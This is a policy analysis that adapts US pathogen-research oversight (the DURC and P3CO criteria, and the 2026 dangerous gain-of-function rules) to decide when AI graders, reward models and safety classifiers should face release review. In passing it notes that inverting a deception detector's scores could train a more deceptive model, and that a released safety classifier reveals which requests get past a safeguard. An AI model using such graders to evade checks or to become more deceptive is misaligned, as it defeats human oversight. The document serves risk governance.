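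The frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 offer another starting point. According to the Congressional Research Service, both include biological risks, offensive cyber operations and loss of control of AI systems. Loss of control is the hardest to use in a release rule, because a grader that detects deception could train a more deceptive model if someone reversed its scores, but outside researchers also need such graders to check whether models are honest.

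Pannu and colleagues set a useful precedent for defining the outcomes by listing AI capabilities that could contribute to each of the seven DURC effects from 2012. Most of these capabilities involve design, but the list also includes rapid screening methods whose results could be used to train models to predict traits such as virulence. Such a model is a grader. The biological effects don't transfer to other hazards, since a cyberattack, for example, has no host range. A general filter would therefore have to describe what a grader's score can teach or reveal.

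Three outcomes would cover most of the worrying cases. A grader might distinguish working hazardous outputs from ones that fail, as a program does when it runs cyberattacks to see whether they work. It might pick the most dangerous of many candidates, as the toxicity predictor did in the drug discovery experiment. Or it might show which outputs would get past a safeguard against a listed hazard, which resembles the DURC outcome of evading detection.

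A developer can test a finished grader, an advantage over biology, where reviewers have to predict the result of a proposed experiment. Specialists could mark a set of hazardous answers and compare their marks with the grader's. The grader would then meet the "reasonably anticipated" standard if it ranked hazardous answers correctly, or if experts expected it to do so after a small change.

The third test needs the most adaptation. Flipping the sign of a score is a minor modification, so a program that rewards correct spelling meets this test as easily as a toxicity predictor. Used alone, the test would cover the whole Skywork series, every politeness score and every spam classifier. It would also fail to single out verifiers of working cyberattacks, which need no modification.

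The standard is how much work separates the released grader from serious harm. Changing a sign, a threshold or a few lines of a rubric is a minor modification, and so is brief further training on data that anyone can download. Pannu and colleagues describe a team that left viruses infecting humans, animals and other complex organisms out of the training data for an open genomic model. Within weeks, other scientists had trained the model on such viruses. Collecting new judgements from virologists would be a major modification, because anyone who can do that has little need for the released grader. Reversing a politeness score is trivial, but it would take much more work to make the score help anyone build a weapon.

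The 2024 definition contains no explicit comparison with what people can already obtain. A filter for graders should include one, or it will catch many tools that have close substitutes. The table applies this filter to graders discussed earlier, and the entries are judgements.

| Grader | Listed hazard? | Listed outcome? | Adds a serious threat after minor changes? | In scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
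| General reward model, such as Skywork | No | No | – | No |
| Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench | No | No | – | No |
| Broad safety classifier, such as Qwen3Guard | In part | Usually not. It recognises harmful content, not whether instructions work. | – | No |
| Toxicity predictor for drug design | Yes | Yes | Disputed. Useful predictions may still fail in the laboratory, and substitutes exist. | Needs case-by-case review |
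| Answer key to the Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | Probably, without any changes | Yes |
| Private classifier guarding a live service against weapons requests | Yes | Yes. It shows which requests get through. | Probably, while the service relies on it | Yes |
| Verifier for one old, patched software flaw | Yes | Yes | No. Free tools do the same. | No |
| Large set of verifiers for unpatched software in wide use | Yes | Yes | Yes, without any changes | Yes |

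A grader or reward model that falls in scope should get a review, not an automatic ban. The 2026 policy's split would work badly here, because a cyberattack verifier achieves its listed outcome by design, and a ban would deprive defenders of it too.

A list of hazards would have the same weakness as a list of pathogens, since developers may assume that anything missing from it is safe. Following the example of Category 2 in the 2024 policy, a grader that clearly meets the outcome and misuse tests for a hazard of comparable severity could go to review even if that hazard is unlisted. The list would also need frequent revision. The 2024 policy provided for possible updates to its agent lists at least every two years, and in the two years after the policy's release, open models came close to expert scores on some practical biology tests.

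## The DURC review criteria, applied to graders

A grader in scope would go to a review. US policies on pathogen research already specify who judges a project, in what order and against which criteria, and most of the criteria suit graders after some rewording. The main difficulty is that nobody can take back a grader's weights once they are public.

### From the investigator to the department

Under the U.S. Government's 2024 policy, a project's lead scientist (the principal investigator) made the first assessment by checking the proposal against the lists of agents and outcomes. If the work seemed to match, the investigator told the funding agency when applying. The agency then judged the proposal's scientific merit in the usual way, so nobody had to do a security review of a project the agency was going to reject.

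If the agency was considering the project, a review body at the investigator's institution took over the assessment. This body needed at least five members, and anyone involved in the project or with a direct financial interest in it could not take part in the review. The members checked the investigator's answers and then considered whether other people could misuse the results, which the first assessment did not cover. The institution had 30 days to tell the agency its decision, and investigators could appeal. Within 90 days of the decision, the institution also had to send a risk-benefit assessment and a draft plan for reducing the risks.

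For research whose results others could misuse (Category 1), the agency's own reviewers decided whether the benefits justified the risks. For research on enhanced pandemic pathogens (Category 2), the agency had to refer the project to its parent department, where a panel with expertise ranging from ethics to law enforcement made a recommendation. The panel's officials could not report directly to the head of the body that might fund the work. Either review had a 90-day target, so a project could wait 180 days after the institution's decision even if everyone was on time.

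Investigators understand their work best, but they also want to do it. The department has less at stake but knows less about the experiment. *Mitigating Risks from Dual-Use Research* (2023), a comment on the planned policy by the think tank Institute for Progress, argues that institutions should make even the first assessment because laboratories often don't follow the methods they propose for spotting risky work. It gives no figures for how often this happens.

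The same conflict of interest exists for graders, because the team that trained a grader knows best what it detects and usually wants to publish the grader. A company or university could copy the first two stages by having researchers complete a short assessment and a separate internal group check it. The later stages are harder to copy because they depend on government funding, and companies train many graders with their own money.

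The U.S. Government's voluntary advice on computational research already comes close to covering graders. The *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) gives the example of a model that predicts which genetic changes would make a pandemic pathogen more virulent or transmissible. It encourages developers of such models to consider the same misuse questions as laboratory scientists, and then to decide whether to publish in full, in part or not at all.

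Most of those questions apply well to graders. Reviewers consider how much skill and equipment misuse would require, how soon it could happen and whether countermeasures exist. They also consider whether similar information is already widely available, which is a rough way to assess marginal risk.

### What the 2026 policy changes

The 2024 policy required a notification only from investigators who thought their work might be in scope. The U.S. Government's July 2026 policy requires every investigator who applies for federal life sciences funding to state in writing whether the work meets the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research. An official at the institution must also certify, under penalty of law, that the application is truthful. Auditors therefore have a signed statement to check even when an investigator says the work does not meet the definition.

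A single government-wide body, the ITPRB, replaces the department-level panels. It has 90 days to review a project where practicable, and no more than 30 days for urgent work on a declared health or agricultural emergency or a critical national security matter. Its members will include officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, medicine, ethics and cybersecurity. The ITPRB must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report publicly each year on its recommendations.

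The agencies that fund the research also set up the body that reviews it, so that body is independent only in a qualified sense. A federally funded research and development centre (an outside organisation that works mainly for the government) will run the body, partly to protect its independence, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency.

The ITPRB may randomly audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. If it audited the full 25%, an investigator who filed one false attestation a year for four years would have a 68% chance of having at least one audited. The ITPRB could audit far fewer, and its auditors would still have to recognise the attestation as false.

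An investigator or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. If research unexpectedly becomes DGOF, investigators must stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours. The same maximum penalty applies to those who fail to recognise and report it. Heavy penalties for honest mistakes could lead cautious scientists to refer harmless projects or avoid some subjects, especially while the definitions remain unclear.

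Nobody yet knows how well this will work. NIH, the main US funder of biomedical research, says in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the current suspension of funding will end once agencies have issued guidance and set up the review process. In November 2026, Harvard Medical School was still telling institutions to watch for that guidance and listing potential DGOF research as paused on *Immediate*, its page that tracks changes in research rules.

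Attestations and audits might work better for graders than for pathogens, because an auditor can download a released grader and run it on test answers but can't easily repeat a virology experiment. The penalty would need to change, because a five-year ban on federal life sciences grants wouldn't deter an AI company that receives none.

### Rewording the eight criteria

The *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), which put P3CO into effect at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), lists eight criteria for the department's panel. The panel had to recommend against funding any project that failed even one. The 2024 policy kept seven in similar words and dropped the requirement for a credible pandemic threat. The 2026 policy leaves the ITPRB to write its own criteria instead of listing any, so the 2017 list is still a useful starting point.

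| Criterion | What HHS asked of pathogen research | Does it carry over? | Version for a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Have independent experts found the research scientifically sound? | Yes | Do independent tests show that the grader measures what its developer claims? |
| Credible threat | Could the pathogen plausibly cause a future human pandemic? | Partly | Could people realistically cause the harm that the grader scores? |
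| Balance | Do the benefits to society justify the risks? | Yes, with a baseline | Do the benefits of the release justify the risk it adds to what people can already do? |
| Safer alternative | Is there no equally effective way to answer the question at less risk? | Yes, but less strictly | Is there no safer form of release that would give legitimate users most of the benefit? |
| Capacity | Can the investigator and institution work safely and respond to accidents and security breaches? | Only while the developer keeps control | Can the developer protect what it withholds, and is the rest safe to release without any way to recall it? |
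| Communication | Will the researchers communicate the results responsibly? | Yes, as a central question | Has the developer made a separate decision about the weights, rubric, labelled data and paper? |
| Oversight | Does the funding arrangement allow continuing oversight? | Not in this form | Where the risk requires it, does a contract or service agreement let someone check how people use the grader? |
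| Ethics | Is the research ethically justifiable? | Yes | Is the release justifiable to those who bear the risk, and any restriction to those who lose access? |

A grader that accurately recognises dangerous answers is more useful both to safety researchers and to someone training a harmful model. Reviewers should therefore use the same accuracy tests to judge the grader's quality and its risk.

HHS presumably included the credible threat criterion to keep researchers from creating a dangerous pathogen merely to study something that would never arise in nature. The criterion works only for projects already known to be hazardous. Reviewers who applied it literally to a reward model for polite conversation would reject the model because it involves no credible threat. They would need to apply the scope filter first to exempt harmless graders.

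The wording on safer alternatives has the opposite problem, because it would let almost any open release of a grader pass. HHS required that there be no "feasible, equally efficacious" method with less risk. For a grader, the alternative is often a scoring service instead of downloadable weights, and a service is rarely quite as good for research. Lee and colleagues, for example, had to repeat their checks when the paid classifier they were studying changed version. Under HHS's wording, even a small disadvantage like that would rule out the service as an alternative. A looser standard of equivalence would count the service if it gave legitimate users most of what they needed.

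The capacity criterion would be too strict if reviewers applied it literally. HHS wanted institutions that could respond quickly and take corrective action. A developer that hosts a grader can close an account or shut down the service, but one that has published the weights can do neither, so every open release in scope would fail. A more sensible rule would require control only over the parts that would be dangerous if misused.

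A virologist usually publishes after the experiment, so the panel has to predict what the paper will reveal. Releasing a grader is itself communication, so the communication criterion is central to the review. The 2024 guidance lists options ranging from immediate publication to complete secrecy. In between, researchers can remove particular details, share them only with selected people or delay publication until an agreed condition is met. A grader's developer could publish a paper immediately, share the rubric with vetted laboratories and keep the labelled data private.

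The oversight criterion depends on grants, because an agency can attach conditions to its money and stop paying if the recipient breaks them. For a grader without public funding, a contract with each user could partly replace grant conditions, but a developer has little practical control over someone who downloaded the weights anonymously.

The ethics criterion needs the least rewriting. HHS named values including justice, respect for persons and scientific freedom, and the 2024 guidance adds questions about who would receive the benefits and who would bear the risks. Restricting a safety classifier would mostly hurt small developers that can't build their own, and reviewers should count that harm against restricting it.

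### Three invented cases

In the first case, a company has trained a general preference reward model on comparisons of everyday answers. It removed harmful content before training and wants to publish the weights.

In the second, a non-profit has trained a safety classifier to help small developers screen their products. For most kinds of harmful content, the classifier recognises only the subject. But for biological and chemical weapons, specialists labelled the examples and the score reflects how much practical help an answer gives, so the classifier is in scope. The non-profit wants to publish the weights and the labelled data.

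In the third case, specialists at a university have written rubrics for marking expert answers about hazardous laboratory work. An LLM judge applies the rubrics and usually agrees with the specialists. The university wants to publish the complete grader so anyone can test whether an AI model gives dangerous help.

| Criterion | General reward model | Safety classifier | Rubric grader |
|---|---|---|---|
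| Soundness | Met, if it does well on independent tests | Met, if outside testers confirm its error rates | Met, if other specialists agree with its scores |
| Credible threat | Not applicable | Met for the weapons score | Met |
| Balance | Met. Similar graders are free. | Met for most content, doubtful for the weapons score | Probably not met for public release |
| Safer alternative | Met. Restricting it would barely reduce the risk. | Not met. Labels that mark only the subject would suit most users. | Not met. Most testers need scores, not the rubrics. |
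| Capacity | Met. No recall is needed. | Not met for the weapons score and its data | Met only if the host has good security |
| Communication | Publish everything | Publish a revised classifier and withhold the weapons data | Publish the general method and overall results |
| Oversight | None needed | None needed for the revised version | Agreements with users and records of use |
| Ethics | Met | Met after the changes | Met for restricted access |
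| Result | Release | Release after changes | Restricted access only |

The reward model should never reach a full review, because it has no connection to a listed hazard. If it were reviewed anyway, the balance criterion would be enough to justify release, because releasing the model adds so little risk that even a modest benefit outweighs it.

For the classifier, the decision depends on whether a safer alternative exists. Most small developers want to block conversations about weapons and don't need to know exactly how useful each answer would be to an attacker. The non-profit could retrain the weapons category on labels that record only a conversation's subject. Hiding the detailed score from users would not be enough, because anyone with the weights could recover it or retrain the classifier to display it. A large AI laboratory might need the detailed score for its own tests, and the non-profit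 could share the original classifier privately with that laboratory.

The government has divided a project in a similar way before. In 2019 HHS's panel considered an influenza research programme in which only part of the work involved enhanced pandemic pathogens, and judged that part unacceptable as proposed. ASPR reports that NIH funded the rest of the programme but not that part.

The safer alternative criterion is also decisive for the rubric grader, but here the safer alternative is to restrict access. Retraining can't remove the danger, because the rubrics' expert knowledge is useful for both testing and misuse. A secure institution could instead score answers for approved testers without showing them the rubrics.

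Restricted access would still inconvenience researchers, because outsiders could not inspect the rubrics for mistakes. A university might also lack the staff to run a secure service. It could ask a few independent specialists to check the rubrics and let a better-equipped institution host the grader. If no institution could host it securely, the capacity criterion would not be met either, and the university should share only its general findings.

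The result could also change over time. If a free judge could later score the same answers equally well, restricting this judge would achieve little. The rubrics might still be sensitive, since they explain what a correct answer contains, which a score alone doesn't do.

### What a risk mitigation plan would contain

Approval often comes with conditions, and the risk mitigation plan records them. Under the U.S. Government's 2024 guidance, a plan includes the names of the people responsible, the dates and findings of each review, and how the institution will reduce every risk the reviewers identified.

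The guidance lists measures to reduce the risk. Some, such as staff training and suitable containment, are usually already in place. New measures might include redesigning an experiment, strengthening security or checking, before the research begins, that drugs and vaccines work against a modified organism. The institution also needs to control the organism from its creation to its destruction, including during any transfers. If these measures can't reduce the risk enough, the agency should consider asking for redactions or refusing to fund the work.

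The U.S. Government's 2026 policy focuses more on preventing the dangerous result. The plan must include changes to the experiment that ensure no DGOF research occurs, with safeguards such as cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access and advance notice to journals. Under the definition, this is "not a plan on how to allow for" DGOF or potential DGOF research. That is confusing, because potential DGOF research can go ahead after review, but only with such a plan. The drafters probably meant that the plan must remove the danger, not merely manage it.

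A plan for the rubric grader could use the same structure:

| Part of a pathogen plan | Counterpart for the rubric grader |
|---|---|
| Named officials and a record of reviews | A named person who can suspend access, and a record of who tested the grader and what they found |
| Changes to the experiment | Scores that give no explanation of what an answer got wrong |
| Control of the organism from creation to destruction | A list of every copy of the rubrics, data and weights, including contractors' copies and backups, with dates for deletion |
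| Laboratory access and training | Identity checks for users, and security training for staff who can see the rubrics |
| Tests of drugs and vaccines before the work starts | An attempt by the developer's own staff to train a model on the scores, to see whether monitoring detects it |
| Decisions about publication | Separate decisions about the paper, rubrics, labelled data, weights and scores |
| Progress reports and yearly review | A review every year and after any leak or major release of an open model |

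Capping the number of scores each user can request would also help. A training run like those of Lee and colleagues needs tens of thousands of scores, while a safety test can often use far fewer, so a cap would interfere with large training runs more than with ordinary testing. Several users could still combine their allowances.

The plan for the revised classifier would be much shorter, since the non-profit can't monitor people who download it. Before the non-profit publishes it, outside testers would need to confirm that the new weapons category recognises the subject without ranking answers by how useful they are. The non-profit would also have to secure or delete the original weights and the specialists' labels.

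A plan should specify when its restrictions will end. The 2024 guidance allows researchers to delay publication until the risk has fallen below an agreed level. A grader's developer could promise to reconsider the restrictions when a freely available judge matches the grader's accuracy on the same test answers. Without such a condition, the restrictions might continue for years after they stopped protecting anyone.

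### Whether two panels would agree

A fair review of a grader should reach the same result whoever is on the panel. Critics can reasonably doubt that reviewers will weigh risks and benefits consistently, because none of these policies specifies how much benefit is enough. The 2024 guidance describes its method as qualitative. It accepts answers such as "highly likely" and "with great difficulty", and relies on debate among people with different backgrounds to expose weak assumptions.

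The balance criterion is worded inconsistently. HHS's 2017 version required that the risks be justified when compared with the benefits. In the 2024 policy, the benefits must justify the risks. The guidance issued the same day requires the potential benefits to be justified "as compared to the potential risks to society", which doesn't quite make sense. The intention is clear enough, but none of the versions gives a panel a way to decide when the benefits and risks are close.

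GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), an audit by Congress's watchdog, found that HHS had no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant, although agencies used that phrase to decide which projects to send to HHS's panel. GAO concluded that this allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations" and that HHS could not be sure it was reviewing every project it should. Because the audit relied on documents and interviews, it shows that agencies could have applied the rule inconsistently, but not how often they did.

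The 2024 policy defined the phrase, but its reference to a "non-trivial likelihood" still left room for disagreement. The U.S. Government presents the 2026 policy as a "single, clear standard" to replace several subjective ones. But the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording could make the rules harder to follow. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology complained that the policy "broadly defines" the research it restricts.

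HHS's past decisions don't settle the matter either. Its panel reviewed only a few projects, approving two with changes and rejecting the enhanced-pathogen work in two others. ASPR has not published the details of the rejected proposals because NIH did not fund them, so outsiders can't give those proposals to a second panel and compare the results.

Evidence from graders suggests that vague instructions are a problem. Lee and colleagues' two annotators agreed about harm barely more often than chance would predict. They were labelling short texts, not conducting a full review, so a trained panel might do better. But a panel guided only by the word "harmful" could easily have the same difficulty.

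The Institute for Progress suggests several ways to make judgements more consistent. Standard questionnaires would ensure that institutions consider the same issues, and federal officials could check a sample of their decisions. A team of forecasters could use the outcomes of similar research to estimate the probability of dangerous results. Where possible, numerical thresholds would replace general descriptions. Under existing rules, for example, a strain of Newcastle disease virus, which infects birds, counts as virulent if it scores at least 0.7 on a standard test in day-old chicks.

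Graders are well suited to this approach because reviewers can measure how much more accurate a grader is than the best free judge. A rule might require restrictions if the difference exceeds ten percentage points. The threshold would be a matter of judgement, but two panels using the same test should usually reach the same result. Their result could still be wrong if the test answers were poorly chosen or the specialists who marked them made mistakes.

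Anyone setting up grader reviews should also measure agreement directly, by giving the same cases to two panels that don't consult each other. The overall agreement rate can be misleading when most graders are harmless. Suppose each panel restricts ten of 100 graders, and the panels agree on 90 of the 100 decisions. They would have only five restricted graders in common, and they would have agreed on about 82 decisions even if each had chosen its ten at random.

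Some judgements will remain subjective, particularly about ethics and the value of future research. The safer-alternative criterion is easier to apply because reviewers only compare two ways of releasing the same grader. Reviewers who disagree about the probability of a biological attack can still agree that a tester who needs scores doesn't also need the rubrics.

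## Where DURC oversight failed, and what that means for graders

Even a consistent panel can't prevent harm from dangerous projects that never reach it, or that reach it after the results are out. US oversight of pathogen research had both problems, along with gaps in coverage, secrecy, abrupt policy changes and rules that covered harmless work. Some of these were design failures that would have occurred even if everyone had followed the rules, while others occurred because officials applied workable rules slowly or not at all.

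### Projects that never reached the reviewers

HHS's P3CO panel, which judged research on enhanced pandemic pathogens, reviewed four projects in total, two of them from a backlog. According to ASPR, those two had passed scientific review in 2013 and lost their gain-of-function funding in the 2014 pause, and the funding agency referred them to the panel in 2018. Only two more followed, in 2019 and 2024. All four came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), one of NIH's 27 institutes and centres.

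A count of only four doesn't prove that the panel missed anything, because P3CO covered a narrow category of research that few agencies fund. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that, as of September 2022, they had received no requests to fund such work. NIH identified 21 projects affected by the 2014 pause, but the pause used a different definition, so that figure doesn't show how many projects the panel should have seen.

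HHS couldn't know either, because the panel saw only what funding agencies sent it. GAO found in 2023 that the agencies had no standard for what "reasonably anticipated" meant. One expert told GAO that some people could take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. An agency using the first reading would refer an experiment with a 60% chance of producing an enhanced pathogen, while an agency using the second would not.

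HHS and CDC officials agreed that the definition left room for interpretation, but NIH officials called the criteria well defined. However, NIAID had written its own guidance on when to refer a project, which GAO took as a sign that staff needed more clarity. That guidance is also the best defence of the oversight record, because it told staff to err on the side of inclusion, and an internal committee checked the projects that programme officers had flagged. If NIAID followed it, the number of missed projects may be small.

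GAO recommended that HHS write a standard, but HHS had not done so by December 2025, nearly three years later, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026). However, HHS and other departments have implemented all but nine of the 58 recommendations GAO has made over the past decade on the safety and security of pathogen research.

A grader regime that relied on developers to refer their own work would have the same weakness, since a referral could delay them by months. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy partly fixes this weakness for pathogens. Funding agencies must look for risky projects that investigators failed to identify, and the ITPRB receives investigators' positive and negative statements, so it can check unreferred projects for mistakes.

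A similar rule for graders could require developers to file a short entry before every release, including releases they consider harmless. Auditors could then test a sample of these graders. Unreported graders would be easier to find than unreported laboratory experiments, because auditors could search public sites such as Hugging Face, although the weights would already be public by then.

### The H5N1 papers

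In 2011, two NIH-funded teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier led one in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. NSABB, the US government's biosecurity advisory board, examined the work only after the teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

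In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. By then the journals' reviewers had read the papers, and Fouchier had described the results at a conference. There was no agreed way to give the withheld details to scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

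The board had reasons for the change. The revised papers showed more clearly that the airborne viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested, and supporters argued that knowing the mutations would help health officials watch for dangerous strains. But by the time the board voted again, secrecy would have been hard to maintain. The first DURC policy, which required funding agencies to look for such projects themselves, came out the same week as that second vote.

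A late review is less dangerous for a grader than for a virus experiment. The H5N1 experiments carried a risk before anyone wrote a paper, because a virus can escape from a laboratory. A grader can't escape from a developer's server in the same way, although someone could steal it. A review shortly before release can therefore still prevent most of the harm.

The advisory board had a chance to intervene because two journals held the flu papers for months while officials argued. But a developer can upload a grader's weights in an afternoon without asking an editor. Even for pathogens, control at publication is still weak. The U.S. Government's 2026 policy suggests that editors "could consider" a stricter review for papers on potential dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, but doesn't require it.

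Checking earlier also has practical benefits. In the hypothetical case of the safety classifier, if someone had asked a few questions before the specialists labelled the weapons answers, the non-profit would have avoided the cost of retraining, and the sensitive dataset would never have existed.

### Research outside the rules

The clearest gap in coverage involved horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believe no longer exists in nature. David Evans and Ryan Noyce at the University of Alberta rebuilt the virus from mail-order DNA fragments for about $100,000, and their work became public in 2017. Tonix, an American drug company that wanted to develop a vaccine, paid for it. Horsepox is not a serious danger to people, but critics worried that the same method could recreate smallpox, which officially survives in only two laboratories.

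US policy did not cover this project for three reasons. The experiment took place in Canada, a private company funded it, and horsepox was not among the 15 listed agents, although the smallpox virus was. Closing one of these gaps would have left the other two. *PLOS ONE*'s committee on dual-use research reviewed the paper and decided that the benefits outweighed the risks. The researchers also pointed out that scientists had long known such a reconstruction was possible. That is a marginal risk argument, but people learn more from a working demonstration with published methods than from knowing that something is possible in theory.

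In 2022, Boston University researchers exposed a different gap when they put the spike protein of the Omicron variant on an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. Among infected mice bred to be vulnerable to the virus, the early strain killed all, the hybrid killed 80%, and Omicron killed none. The university argued that the experiment had made the virus less dangerous, since the hybrid was less lethal than the early strain. Critics compared the hybrid with Omicron and concluded that the experiment had made the virus more dangerous.

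The two sides also disagreed about whether anyone should have told the funder. NIAID said the team had not mentioned the experiment in its grant application or progress reports. The university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself and that NIAID's money had only supported tools used in the work. The university's biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the experiment. The case is awkward for both sides because the rules did not make clear which virus to use for comparison or how much federal money brought an experiment into scope.

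In early 2023, NSABB found P3CO's definition too narrow because it focused on pathogens that were already likely to cause a pandemic and could miss a milder one that an experiment had made much worse. The board also wanted to end the blanket exemptions for surveillance and vaccine development and extend the DURC policies beyond the 15 agents.

Private funding has been the most persistent gap in oversight. According to GAO, the board recommended as early as 2016 that officials look for ways to oversee this research "regardless of funding source". The 2026 policy still doesn't fully do this. Institutions that receive federal life sciences money must report privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF research once a year. Those without such money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight, although refusing could affect their chances of federal funding later. An interagency group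 will consider broader controls, but according to the policy, stopping all DGOF research would require a new law.

Since companies train many graders with their own money, the duty to seek review would have to begin when a developer plans to release a hazardous grader. Even then, no single country's rules could cover every developer. Qwen3Guard, for example, comes from a Chinese company.

The Boston dispute would also recur. A developer might find that a new grader is only a small improvement over its own previous version, while a reviewer might find a large improvement over the best free judge. The rules need to specify the comparison in advance, or developers will tend to choose the one that lets them publish.

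### Decisions that outsiders couldn't check

HHS did not publish the names or qualifications of its P3CO reviewers, or explain how they applied the eight criteria. GAO couldn't tell whether the panel had the right expertise. By contrast, NIH publishes how it chooses the scientists who review ordinary grant applications, what it expects of them and how they score proposals.

HHS gave serious reasons for the secrecy. Officials told GAO that staff had received threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. They also wanted to protect applicants' ideas and let reviewers criticise proposals candidly. GAO accepted that some information was sensitive but noted that HHS could describe the panel's expertise without naming its members. The panel's chair had already described its membership to GAO in general terms.

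Because of this secrecy, outsiders still can't tell whether the panel would have allowed the enhanced-pathogen work in one of the four cases it decided. According to GAO, the panel found an influenza project acceptable with extra safety measures, and NIH funded it after the researchers switched to methods that didn't involve enhanced pathogens. According to ASPR, the panel found the enhanced-pathogen part of the project referred in 2019 unacceptable as proposed. The two accounts may describe the same conditional answer in different words, and they agree that NIH didn't fund the enhanced-pathogen work.

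GAO's 2026 report covered pathogen research more broadly and was more favorable about the reviews themselves. It examined the procedures of four HHS agencies and found that the agencies generally assess the risks of both the pathogen and the experiment, and check whether the proposed safeguards are adequate. The agencies can refuse to fund or conduct a project if they can't reduce its risks enough. But HHS tells the public less than it tells other federal officials about how many higher-risk projects it has and how it reduces their dangers. Some HHS officials told GAO they supported sharing general information. The department neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendation to share more, but it promised to work on transparency.

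The ITPRB must name its members, which should make it more open. But naming them could discourage some experts from joining, given the threats that HHS described.

Secrecy would create another problem for graders. A company that withholds a good grader keeps an advantage over its competitors, and it can call the decision a safety measure whether or not the grader is dangerous. A university has less to gain from hiding a virology paper. Reviewers could reduce suspicion about the company's motives by publishing their decision and how much more accurate the grader was than the best free judge, while keeping the hazardous test answers private. Publishing a list of restricted graders would still be risky, because thieves could use it to choose targets.

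### A year without a settled policy

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, the president ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. In the meantime, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it was unclear whether the older rules still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

NIH acted quickly to stop dangerous gain-of-function research. It refused grant applications for such work with due dates after 7 May (University of Minnesota, *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*). On 18 June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) set out how the agency would terminate or suspend existing projects. Researchers had until 30 June, less than two weeks later, to check their own work against the new definition and report anything affected (Washington Examiner, *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*).

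The replacement policy arrived on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The 90 days it allowed for creating the ITPRB ended on 18 October, and the 120 days it gave funding agencies to issue guidance ended on 17 November. Another passage in the policy gives the heads of departments and agencies 180 days to issue guidance. Institutions also have 180 days to set up their own review bodies, and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Federal policy updates for life sciences researchers* lists 17 January 2027 as the date for full implementation.

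There is no public sign that the ITPRB has begun work. In early December 2026, ASPR had posted no reviews by the new body and was still promising to explain how the body would operate "at a later date". The delay prolongs the suspension, so projects that might pass a review have had no way to get one for over 17 months.

An administration that considers existing oversight too weak can reasonably pause research to prevent new dangerous experiments while officials write better rules. A pause is harder to defend when there is no working process for resuming the research. The government had already tried a pause between 2014 and 2017, so officials could have foreseen that writing new rules would take longer than four months.

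The system was also easy to overturn because it consisted largely of executive policies, which a president can replace without Congress. Bills introduced in the Senate and the House in March 2025 would have created an independent review board by law, which would be harder to undo but also slower to correct.

A similar gap would affect graders differently. When the government suspends funding for pathogen research, most of the work stops. A company that trains graders with its own money could keep training and publishing them while no review was in force. It could even rush a release to avoid a stricter rule it expected. A new grader policy would therefore need to keep the old review running until the new one was ready.

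### Harmless work caught by the rules

Oversight can also fail by stopping or discouraging research that poses little danger. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the 2025 suspension stopped 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely cause of a sudden pandemic. The suspension also stopped some antibody research that had no direct connection to a pathogen.

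Scientists expect the 2026 policy to discourage more research. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University sees it as an attempt to frighten researchers away from infectious disease work in general. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the United States should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness. Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

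These scientists have a professional interest in the research, and nobody has yet measured how much work the policy has deterred. Still, the suspended tuberculosis projects make their complaint credible. The U.S. Government replies that it doesn't intend to impede basic or applied research and that the policy permits the development of essential medical products. HHS has also praised the policy.

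Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long supported tighter rules, fears officials could apply this policy too loosely or too strictly, as 虎嗅网 reports. A vague rule can lead to both problems, because a confident applicant may go ahead with risky work while a cautious one abandons something harmless.

It is also hard to say how much the country loses when this research stops. In 2023 GAO credited this type of work with helping produce influenza vaccines. Its 2026 report found that gain-of-function research of concern had improved scientists' understanding of how pathogens infect people and spread, but that experts broadly disagreed about how far it had led directly to vaccines and treatments. That review drew on 11 publications, seven of them commentaries, and on interviews with eight experts, so it gives a fair picture of the disagreement but can't settle it.

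Paperwork is a more certain drawback. COGR, an association of research institutions, judged that the 2024 policy placed "substantial new burdens" on researchers, reviewers and administrators. Institutions spent a year preparing for that policy before the president's order overtook it. They must now set up new review bodies, appoint an official contact and submit new statements with their grant applications (FASEB's *Washington Update*).

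Reviews can be slow even when they end in approval. The two influenza projects from the backlog passed scientific review in 2013 but didn't get their gain-of-function funding back until 2019. They spent most of that time waiting for a policy rather than being reviewed. A grader could be obsolete long before such a wait ended. NVIDIA released one large grader in March 2026 and a bigger one in June, so even a 90-day review would last about as long as the gap between the two releases.

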